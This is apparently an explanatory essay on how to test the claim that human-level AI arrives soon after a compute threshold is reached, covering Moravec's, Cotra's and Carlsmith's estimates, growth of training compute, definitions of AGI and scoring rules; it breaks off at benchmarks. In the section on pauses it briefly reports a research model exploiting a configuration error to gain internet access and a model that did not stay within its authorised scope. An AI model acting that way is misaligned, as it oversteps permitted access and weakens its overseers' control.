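# How to test the claim that human-level AI follows soon after enough compute

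## The claim that human-level AI follows compute

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would be a machine able to do roughly the range of mental work that people do. Many forecasts of its arrival are based on computing power. They reason that a human brain uses a finite amount of computation and that computation gets cheaper every year, so machines as capable as people should appear at about the time someone can afford as much computation as a brain uses. The bold form of this idea, the fast-follow claim, is that human-level AI arrives within a few years of a stated amount of computing power becoming available. That amount is the compute threshold, and the time between reaching it and the arrival of human-level AI is the lag.

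### What compute measures

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. Today's supercomputers can do about 10^18 FLOP/s, according to *superintelligent ai is possible in the 2020s*, a post on the forum LessWrong. At that rate, a machine does about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP in a day.

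Training an AI model and running it need very different amounts of compute. A developer trains a model in one long computation, which adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit data, and then runs the finished model whenever somebody uses it. In a forecast, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that running a human-level program would take about 10^16 FLOP/s and training it would take about 10^33 FLOP, according to a review by the blogger Scott Alexander that the wiki page *Moore's Law* reproduces. At 10^16 FLOP/s, the finished program would need more than three billion years to perform as many operations as its training took. A forecast that there will be enough compute to run a human-level program therefore doesn't show that there will be enough to train one.

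Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a stated base year. For example, if a laboratory in 2026 needs 10^24 FLOP for a result that took 10^25 FLOP with 2023 methods, then a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 counts as 10^27 FLOP of effective compute in 2023 terms. A laboratory can therefore reach a threshold stated in effective compute through better algorithms alone.

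### From the retina to a date

In the hardware argument, a forecaster estimates how much computing the brain does, extrapolates the price of computing power to find when that much will be affordable, and uses that date to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed this argument most fully.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimates the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina. He chose the retina because neuroscientists understand it well and robot vision programs do similar work. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching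 it would take about 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). As a cross-check, Moravec points to Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of the estimate, and Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.

Forecasters like the extrapolation step because computing prices are easier to predict than inventions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, noted in 2016 that the amount of computation a given sum will buy in 20 years is probably easier to predict than the computing architecture that will supply it. The forecast still depends heavily on how quickly computing power doubles. Moravec wrote in *Rise of the Robots*, a December 1999 article, that the typical personal computer was a million times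 too weak, a gap of 20 doublings. The gap closes in 20 years at one doubling a year, his figure for the 1990s, but takes 30 years at 18 months a doubling and 40 at two years. Moravec's own estimate of "about 30 or 40 years" fits the slower pace of earlier decades, although he presents it as based on the current pace.

Reading off the date is the weakest step, since it assumes that capable machines arrive when capable hardware does. Moravec's evidence is that robot vision programs could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, complex grey patches at 10 MIPS, and a road at 100 MIPS. This is decent evidence that weak hardware had been holding the field back, but much weaker evidence that hardware was the only constraint, because the programmers were also getting better over the same decades.

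Alexander's review also includes an objection to the starting point from the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that an AGI must too, so Yudkowsky asks why the brain's processing rate should constrain an AGI any more than its power use does. The brain does prove that this much computation can be enough, which is the usual answer, but only with the brain's own algorithm. A less efficient algorithm might need much more.

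### What Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg predicted

Moravec's estimates moved over 25 years, and Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gives his own account of how.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second for a brain | Machine | When it would exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years, with an Apollo-scale effort |
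| 1988, in the book *Mind Children* | 10^13 | A $10 million supercomputer, then a $1,000 personal computer | Before 2010, then by 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | In the 2020s |
| 1999 | 10^14 | A typical personal computer | About 2030 to 2040 |

Moravec's 1988 book predicted a supercomputer with the power of a brain by 2010, and human-level AI later. Later writers often credit him with predicting the AI itself for 2010. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, for example, has an imagined Moravec announce strong AI for "somewhere around 2010". Kirkus Reviews quoted the 1988 book's opening line as "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", or by 2038. A description of the book on the Social Science Research Council's site gives human equivalence "within forty years", or by 2028. In *Robot* (Moravec, 1999), according to the publisher's summary, machines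 reach human intelligence by 2040. His date for AI therefore slipped by between two and twelve years. The popular version, in which it slipped from 2010 to 2040, compares his date for hardware with his date for AI.

The hardware arrived early. Moravec records that in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than 10^13 operations per second. That meets the 1988 threshold at less than the 1988 price. A claim that human-level AI would follow within five years of reaching that threshold would have failed in 2009. But Moravec had by then raised his estimate tenfold, and he remarked that nobody was offering supercomputers to roboticists. Both points are reasonable, but together they show how easily a threshold can be changed after the fact.

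The inventor Ray Kurzweil set the figure at 10^16 calculations per second in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a hundred times Moravec's, and expected human-level AI in the late 2020s. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the mean, and was 90% sure it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He projected that supercomputers would reach 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020 and concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore". His date depended on finding the right algorithms, and he guessed that machine learning would produce a working substitute for the brain's cortex within ten years. In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how he could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when equally informed people disagreed with him.

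### How uncertain the threshold is

Grace (2015), a post by Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts, used several estimates of the brain's computing power to calculate what matching hardware would cost to run. At 2015 prices, it would cost about $3 an hour by Moravec's estimate and about $1,000 by Kurzweil's. Three estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which assume that a computer must imitate the brain in increasingly fine biological detail, give $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour. Grace observed that if Moravec was right and hardware mattered far more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun.

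Two years later the project turned this into a formula. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) asks when a dollar will buy as much computation from a machine as it does from a human brain:

T = log_R(H/C)

Here T is the number of years to wait, H is the performance per dollar at which hardware competes with a person, C is current performance per dollar, and R is the factor by which that performance grows each year. T is therefore the number of times C must be multiplied by R to reach H.

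For H, AI Impacts took the brain to perform 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s and a person to earn about $100 an hour. Hardware that lasts three years and costs the same per hour would have a purchase price of about $2.6 million. Dividing gives 0.4 to 13 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. Cheap hardware in 2017 gave 0.3 to 30 × 10^9, and R lay between 1.16 and 1.78. The two extremes are then:

- log_1.16(0.4 × 10^10 / 30 × 10^9) = −14 years, so the hardware already existed by about 2003
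- log_1.16(13 × 10^10 / 0.3 × 10^9) = 41 years, so it arrives in about 2058

Both ends use the slow growth rate. With R at 1.78, the same inputs give a range of roughly −3.5 to 10.5 years, which ends in 2028. AI Impacts used full probability distributions and gave some weight to much wider estimates of the brain. It estimated a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would come later.

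If hardware matters much more than software, human-level AI should arrive at about the same time as the hardware, which had a 30% chance of arriving by 2017. Human-level AI had not arrived by then, which AI Impacts counts as "some evidence" against hardware mattering that much, but the evidence is weak. Under the strictest form of the claim, with no lag at all, there was a 70% chance of seeing no human-level AI by 2017, compared with close to 100% if hardware hardly matters. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another, is 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Someone who began with even odds between the two views would lower the hardware view from 50% to 41%. If the claim allows a lag of a few years, the shift is smaller still.

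### Three claims under one name

People who say that AI follows compute may mean any of three things.

The scaling version of the claim is that known methods are sufficient for human-level AI given enough compute, so the lag is short because nothing remains to be discovered. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk and governance, described the intuition in an interview quoted in Issawiki's *Hardware argument for AI timelines*. If computing power is the main driver of progress, and developers already train systems with an amount not wildly different from what a brain uses, then perhaps human-level AI would not need much more.

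According to the search version of the claim, the methods are still missing, but abundant compute leads researchers to them quickly. Legg argued that a faster computer is a better tool for finding algorithms and also makes less efficient algorithms good enough. Moravec had a similar idea in the 1970s, when he imagined his giant machine as "a platform to evolve the algorithms". The lag is short in this version too, but only if researchers find new methods during it.

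The necessity version says that human-level AI needs a great deal of compute and may still take decades after the compute is there. Hardly anyone disputes it. Because it allows a lag of forty years, it is not a fast-follow claim, and no test lasting two to ten years can count against it. But people often take evidence for necessity as evidence for the bolder versions. Moravec's vision ladder, for example, shows that robots could not follow roads on 1 MIPS, but not that they will do whatever people do on 100 million MIPS.

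### The view that ideas are the bottleneck

The opposing view is as old as Moravec's. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held in the 1970s that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

A more recent statement is *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, a blog post from about 2021. It predicts that neural networks of any size will never beat the human brain in every domain, because they learn too inefficiently from data, and that the brain uses a radically different learning algorithm. It also predicts that a handful of scientific papers could describe that algorithm, and that once the mathematics is public, the algorithm will run at scale on silicon in under ten years. The author gave all this a probability of at least 10%. The post dates from the time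 of GPT-3, so its judgement of neural networks is based on systems several generations old.

The post is still useful because its overhang view also predicts a short lag, though it counts from when somebody publishes the idea rather than from when the compute exists, as the fast-follow claim does. One commenter gave 95% to the claim about inefficient networks and much less than 5% to the claim about ten years, partly because he doubted that present hardware comes near a brain with thousands of connections per neuron. So someone can agree that current methods waste data and still think there isn't enough compute yet.

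The disagreement with the scaling version is therefore about whether more compute and data can make up for a learner that needs far more examples than a person does. The disagreement with the search version is narrower. Both sides think an idea is missing, but they disagree about whether more compute would help people find it sooner.

### Insects, lizards and mice

If intelligence follows compute, the pattern should already have appeared for smaller brains. Garfinkel reports, in a comment that Issawiki also quotes, that he often used to hear an argument based on insects. According to this argument, AI systems had recently reached roughly insect-level intelligence at about the time developers reached insect-level compute, so human-level intelligence should come with human-level compute, perhaps soon.

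Garfinkel thought that people gave the argument too much weight. Nobody had said clearly what insect-level intelligence is, or how to compare a program's behaviour with an insect's. People had also made the same observation before. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that AI had reached approximately insect level in the 1970s, thanks to insect-level computers. Moravec said much the same of the machines of the 1980s, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks built a research programme on insect-like robots in the 1990s. If observers can match the machines of four different decades to insects, the match depends more on the observers than on the machines. However, some of these writers may have used "insect-level" loosely, to mean "not very clever", as a reply to Garfinkel suggested.

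It is also not settled whether machines have reached insect level in the physical world. In *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?*, Marshall and Barron (2024) contrast the enormous compute and long training of robots based on transformers with what insects can do with tiny brains. Transformers are the design behind today's language models. Marshall has a stake in the question because he is also affiliated with the company Opteran Technologies.

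The idea behind the argument is better than its execution. Issawiki proposes finding the year when mouse-level or dog-level compute became cheap and the year when a machine matched that animal, then using the gap to predict the human case. One of Moravec's forecasts allows a similar test. In 1999 he expected person-sized robots with lizard-like minds of 5,000 MIPS by about 2010, able to do almost any simple household chore. According to a later text of his that Grace quotes, home computers had reached about 10,000 MIPS by 2009, but the robot he predicted did not exist. This is evidence against a short lag, though only for one animal and for a task that also needs good hands and a paying market.

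### Why waiting is not a test

Waiting to see whether human-level AI appears is a weak test of the claim. The estimates that Grace collected differ by a factor of several hundred billion, so whenever human-level AI fails to appear, a defender can say that the threshold still lies ahead. On AI Impacts' figures, the chance that the hardware exists rises to 75% by 2040. If there were still no human-level AI in that year, after 23 years of waiting, the likelihood ratio against even the zero-lag claim would be only 1/0.25, or 4.

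The arrival of human-level AI would also be hard to interpret. If it appeared in 2031, compute would have grown by then, but so would the stock of algorithms, the training data and the number of researchers. Supporters of the scaling version, the search version and the overhang view could each claim success, unless somebody had recorded beforehand what each group expected along the way, such as whether old methods would keep improving with scale alone.

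Moravec said he would be proved wrong if specific human or animal skills eluded robots "even after they have enough computer power to match the whole brain". That is more than most forecasters offer, but he didn't list the skills or set a deadline. Legg predicted that when human-level AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it. Without a written definition agreed in advance, nobody could show whether Legg or the sceptics were right.

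## Stating the claim so that it can fail

Before the test begins, someone has to specify five things: the compute threshold, the event that starts the clock, a predicted distribution for the lag, the event that ends it, and at least one rival hypothesis with its own numerical predictions. Moravec supplied a threshold and a rough date, but no end event or rival hypothesis. The threshold comes first because the candidates differ by many powers of ten, and some are so high that a ten-year test would end before the clock started.

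### Thresholds for running a human-level program

The hardware argument sets the threshold at the brain's processing rate. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts and estimated that rate mainly by counting the signals between brain cells. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and a neuron fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, a computer would need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s to match the brain. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

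Carlsmith also found that Moravec's retina argument counts only the detection of edges and motion, and omits the retina's ability to anticipate movement and adapt to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need something like 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from these networks gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that his main range is too low, because the networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

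All these figures are amounts of compute that would be enough, and the minimum could be much lower. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough to build a bridge but not the smallest number that would work. Human-level AI could therefore arrive before anyone reaches the threshold, and the claim has to include a rule for scoring that outcome.

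Developers passed most of these thresholds years ago. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, above the top of Carlsmith's main range. Ten V100 chips at about $10,000 each reached his central figure of 10^15. If the threshold is the compute needed to run a human-level program, developers had met it by 2020, and the deadline for a claim with a five-year lag passed by 2025. A supporter can reply that the program must first be trained. The threshold then becomes the compute needed for training, which is much larger.

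### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known training thresholds come from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). Cotra used six reference points from biology to estimate how much compute developers would need to train a "transformative" model with 2020 methods.

Her lifetime anchor multiplies a brain's 10^15 FLOP/s by the 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) that a person takes to reach peak productivity, which gives 10^24 FLOP. She set the median a thousand times higher, partly because existing models needed far more data than a person does. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text. The evolution anchor counts the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Animals together performed about 10^25 FLOP per second for about 10^16 seconds, which gives 10^41 FLOP.

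Three more anchors start from a neural network that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Cotra calculates the training compute as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's operations per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters. The constants K and α convert P into the number of training examples. H, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty and lets it range from one second to several years, so she splits it into short, medium and long versions. The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long H but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8.

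The last column of the table shows when a single training run would reach each median if runs grew fivefold a year from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in September 2025. These dates are calculated from that assumed growth rate and are not forecasts. They don't account for improvements in algorithms, which lower the thresholds over time.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight | Date reached at 5x a year |
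|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | Mid-2027 |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10^31 | 20% | Late 2031 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | Mid-2035 |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | Late 2036 |
| Neural network, long horizon (9 hours to 32 years) | 10^38 | 15% | Late 2041 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | Early 2046 |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that none of the anchors is high enough. Test designers should take these values from Cotra's own report, because later accounts differ. *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the evolution anchor as 10^45, which is 10,000 times Cotra's value. If compute grows fivefold a year, that difference would delay the start of the clock by 5.7 years.

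It is also unclear how specific the numbers are to 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays an objection from a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated how much less efficient a machine would be than a brain by comparing, for example, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they provide little evidence about the algorithms of 2020. Anyone who borrows an anchor should therefore state a base year, because a threshold in 2020 terms is a different claim from one in 2026 terms.

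### Which training thresholds developers have passed

Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI models, lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 500 times the raw lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP, but a twentieth of the lifetime anchor's median. On published estimates, no run has reached the median of any of the six anchors.

Alexander argues in a retrospective that the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, because AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not AGI. This confuses how quickly a trainer gets feedback, which is what Cotra's horizon describes, with what the finished model can do. The anchor's threshold is also 20,000 times the compute used in the largest known training run, so the period in which human-level AI should follow hasn't begun.

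The published record for training compute may be out of date. Grok 4 held it in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked its forecasters whether anyone would train a model with 10^27 FLOP or more by June 2027. A year later, Epoch AI still listed the same model at the same figure. Had the record grown fivefold in that year, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either growth slowed sharply or developers trained larger models without revealing enough for anyone to estimate their size. RAND's forecasters note that the compute behind frontier models is often proprietary, so secrecy could easily explain the unchanged record, but nobody outside the companies can be sure.

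Even the available estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but labels the figure "speculative" and thinks the true value was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. That fourfold range equals about ten months of growth in training compute. The written claim should name the organisation whose estimate counts, say whether its central or lowest figure has to reach the threshold, and give a fallback measure for when the estimates stop. Data-centre capacity is a reasonable fallback, because satellite images and building permits reveal it even when a company discloses nothing.

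### How the threshold decides whether the test starts

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The number of years until a run reaches threshold T is then

years = log_g(T / (5 × 10^26))

where g is the yearly growth factor. For three round thresholds, counting from September 2025, this gives:

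| Threshold (FLOP) | Years at 4x | Years at 5x | Years at 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 10^33 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| 10^36 | 15.4 | 13.3 | 12.0 |

Consider a ten-year test that begins in October 2026. Compute reaches a threshold of 10^30 in about mid-2030, leaving six years to observe the lag. It reaches 10^33 in September 2034, so a claim that allows a five-year lag is still undecided when the test ends. It does not reach 10^36 before the test ends, so no ten-year test can check a claim that uses that threshold, at least in terms of physical compute.

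Fivefold growth probably can't last that long either. According to *AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, a single frontier training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity, and that capacity grows 2.3-fold a year. If runs grow fivefold a year, one run would need all of it after about 4.8 years, at roughly 10^30 FLOP. After that, runs could grow only as fast as capacity. They would reach 10^33 FLOP after about 13 years instead of 9, and 10^36 after about 21 instead of 13. Faster chip production would shorten these times, but of the three thresholds, only 10^30 would be reached early enough to leave much of a ten-year test period.

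### When the clock starts

Developers could have enough compute for a threshold-sized run well before they do one. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, expects a single Microsoft site to manage over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about the range in Epoch AI's notes, that site could supply the lifetime anchor's 10^28 FLOP in a few months. More generally, if one run uses a fortieth of installed capacity, the clock starts up to 2.3 years earlier when "available" means that somebody could do the run rather than that somebody has done it.

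The simplest rule is to start the clock when the first developer finishes a training run at the threshold. This suits the scaling version of the claim, in which no further discoveries are needed. But the first developer to use that much compute may not have the best methods. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspected that it lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. Under this rule, a single run with inferior methods could start the clock early and make the claim look worse than it is.

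Waiting until several laboratories have enough compute avoids this and adds only a modest delay. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's database trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 if current trends continued. So if compute keeps growing, many companies reach a threshold less than two years after the first one does. Outsiders can also check which companies have enough compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announces estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers use.

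Starting the clock when compute falls to a set price suits the search version of the claim, because researchers must be able to afford enough compute to try many ideas. Chip prices are also public, so they are easier to check than secret training runs. But prices fall more slowly than training runs grow, because developers also keep spending more, so the clock may start many years later than it would with a threshold based on training runs.

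For the scaling version, the fairest date to use is when a third developer completes a run at the threshold. The judge should also record the date of the first run, so that a supporter can't later switch to whichever date fits better.

### Stalls, pauses and withheld models

If compute stops growing before anyone reaches the threshold, the test can't settle the claim. This could well happen. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects that growth may slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. If nothing replaced that third, fivefold growth would fall to about threefold. If compute stops growing after the threshold is reached, the deadline should still apply. The claim is that this amount of compute is enough, so a supporter who then asks for more has conceded that it wasn't.

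Training pauses need a separate rule, as OpenAI showed twice in 2026. In August it stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models that it intended to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* adds that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold. The pause was partial, since smaller-scale training and testing continued, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Powerful Models for Two Weeks on Safety Grounds* in the Russian magazine Profile. The article also cites OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much compute as the models themselves use. If compute grows fivefold a year, an overhead of that size equals about six weeks of growth.

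The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" after it stopped, according to the company statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, or about 1.4% of a five-year lag, and other companies could keep training during both. Stopping the clock for events like these would repeatedly give supporters small extensions but hardly change the result.

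A workable rule stops the clock only while fewer than three developers with threshold-level compute are free to use it, and for no more than one year in total. A government ban or an industry-wide agreement would meet that condition, but a pause at one company wouldn't. Without the limit, a supporter could blame one pause after another for the failure of human-level AI to appear.

Models that companies don't release cause a different problem. In September 2026 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the end event requires a public release, a company could build human-level AI without releasing it, and a true claim would look false. If the company's word is enough, anyone with a financial interest can declare success. The better rule is to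 count an unreleased model only if a named outside body has tested it, and to date the arrival from that test. Companies sometimes allow this kind of access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) mentions that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review.

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2016 study, lists other disruptions that could make a forecast wrong, including societal collapse, reduced interest in AI development because of safety worries, and the exhaustion of easy discoveries. Not all of these should excuse a failed forecast, as societal collapse would, because it has nothing to do with whether the claim is true. People who think ideas are the bottleneck expect easy discoveries to run out, so a supporter who treats that as bad luck is dismissing the evidence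 most likely to refute the claim.

### What counts as human-level AI

The choice of end event can move the expected date by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues review the largest recent survey of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and others, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The median respondent expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2047 but the full automation of labour only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to the need for businesses to adopt the machines. But the survey question was when machines *could* do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anybody used them. On that reading, respondents gave dates 69 years apart for almost the same capability, which suggests that wording affects forecasts more than the adoption explanation implies.

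Answers to a single question aren't stable either. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and the date for full automation was 48 years earlier. Changing how a question is framed, with the definition unchanged, can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. A test that relied on expert opinion to decide whether human-level AI had arrived would have the same instability.

Forecasting organisations write tighter conditions. The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions that depend on specified tests. For the easier one, on "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a conversation test, do well on exams and play an old video game. The harder one also requires robotic skill, such as assembling a model car from instructions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and successful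 amateur forecasters, defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Definition | What the machine must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass a conversation test, exams and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | Pass harder tests, including robotic assembly | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |
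| Survey by Grace and others, every task | Outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Survey by Grace and others, all labour | Be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

Different people answered these questions, so the definitions account for only part of the spread in the answers. Sarma and colleagues also conclude that people with similar training and the same data still disagree when they use the same definition.

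Definitions based on consequences are harder to use. The blog Cold Takes defines its target as AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological progress. Cotra's "transformative" model likewise has to change the world, and she speaks of economic growth rising from 3% to 30% a year. That growth might take years to show up in statistics, even if the model could already do the work. Her compute thresholds also refer to this transformation, so combining her 10^31 FLOP with an exam-based definition creates a new claim that her reasoning doesn't support.

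### An end event that an outsider can check

Muehlhauser proposed a definition of human-level AI that needs little interpretation. The machine must match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. If the definition required every occupation, one difficult job could delay the result for decades, so the 95% threshold leaves room for a few exceptions. The cost limit is generous, since it would allow a machine that costs $1 million an hour to do a job that pays $100 an hour. Without a limit, though, a developer could pass with a demonstration that nobody could afford to repeat.

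Two changes would make this definition fit the fast-follow claim better. First, the list should include only work that a person can do at a computer, because the claim concerns mental ability and robot hands may lag for other reasons. Second, the judge should test a random sample of occupations, because there are hundreds and the judge can't test them all. For example, the judge could draw 50 from a list fixed in advance and require the machine to do at least 45. A machine that can do 95% of the occupations on the list would pass about 96% of the time, and one that can do 80% would pass about 5% of the time.

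For each occupation, the judge would give the same assignments to the machine and to several workers of average skill, and experienced practitioners would grade the results without knowing who had produced them. Some assignments should last weeks, since many jobs are hard partly because they require managing long projects. The developer shouldn't see the sample beforehand, or it could train the machine for those 50 jobs. The test would be expensive, but the judge would only need to run it when a developer had a serious candidate.

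Muehlhauser noticed that with a strict end event, a machine will probably be far better than people in most of the required occupations by the time it reaches human level in the last one. Some observers will then say that human-level AI arrived years earlier. They may be right in some sense, but the test needs a single date, set by an end event that both sides accept before either knows whom it will favour.

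### The lag and a rival hypothesis

A judge cannot score a forecast of "within a few years". A supporter should state the probability that the end event will have happened one, two, three, five and ten years after the clock starts, and leave some probability that it never happens. The estimates in Cotra's report concern what researchers could achieve in "~2-5 years of trying" once they had the compute, so a supporter who adopted one of her thresholds might put most of the probability in that window.

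The rival claim needs the same kind of table. A simple rival is that the threshold makes no difference and human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in any year. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance by 2047 and spreads it evenly over the years gets about 3% a year. The figures below for the fast-follow claim are only illustrative.

| Years after the clock starts | Fast-follow claim | Rival: about 3% a year |
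|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3% |
| 2 | 40% | 6% |
| 3 | 60% | 9% |
| 5 | 80% | 15% |
| 10 | 90% | 28% |

Once both claims have stated probabilities, either result is evidence. If five years pass without human-level AI, the likelihood ratio is 0.85/0.20, or about 4 to 1 in favour of the rival. If it arrives within five years, the ratio is 0.80/0.15, or about 5 to 1 in favour of the fast-follow claim. Stating probabilities also discourages hedging. A supporter who gives only a 20% chance of arrival within five years is hard to prove wrong, but is predicting almost the same thing as the rival, which gives 15%.

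A complete statement of the scaling version could read: "The five-year period starts when a third developer completes a training run of 10^30 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's central estimate. There is an 80% chance that some model will pass the 50-occupation test within that period, which may be extended by at most one year for stoppages. If a model passes before the period starts, the claim is scored as neither right nor wrong." Another supporter might prefer 10^31 FLOP or a price level, which is fine if they choose it before the test.

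### Revising a threshold after a miss

Cotra's lifetime anchor shows how to revise a threshold honestly. Her first median was 10^27 FLOP, which put substantial probability on amounts of compute that companies could already afford. She reasoned that if those amounts were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, or at least made a lot of money from a weaker one. So she ruled out everything below the 10^23 FLOP used for AlphaStar, a game-playing system from 2019, and reduced the probability of amounts between 10^23 and 10^27, which raised the median to 10^28.

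The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, and she also counted that loss against the anchor when she gave it a final weight of only 5%. For example, if an anchor starts with a weight of 10% and 30% of its predictions fail, its weight should fall to about 7%.

A supporter who raises the threshold without lowering the probability they assign to the claim makes it impossible to refute. Suppose the anchor goes through ten such rounds, each of which should eliminate 30% of the remaining probability. A forecaster who started at 10% and updated honestly would finish at about 0.3%, while a supporter who only moved the threshold would still be at 10%. If training runs grow fivefold a year, raising the threshold tenfold every 17 months is enough to keep it out of reach.

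People should still be free to raise their compute threshold, since better neuroscience or better data on training might justify it. The revised threshold is a new claim with its own deadline, and the judge still scores the old claim on its original terms. Under that rule, Moravec's 1988 threshold with a five-year lag still counts as a failed prediction, even though his later estimate may have been better.

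## Choosing benchmarks that can track progress for ten years

The 50-occupation test gives a result only when a developer has a serious candidate, which may not happen for years. Until then, benchmarks have to show whether AI systems are getting close to human level, and how fast. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most are useful for a year or two, but a ten-year test needs readings that a judge can compare across the whole period. A suitable benchmark has:

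- room above current scores, so that a better system can still score higher
- items that developers haven't seen, because the owner keeps them secret or writes new ones for each round
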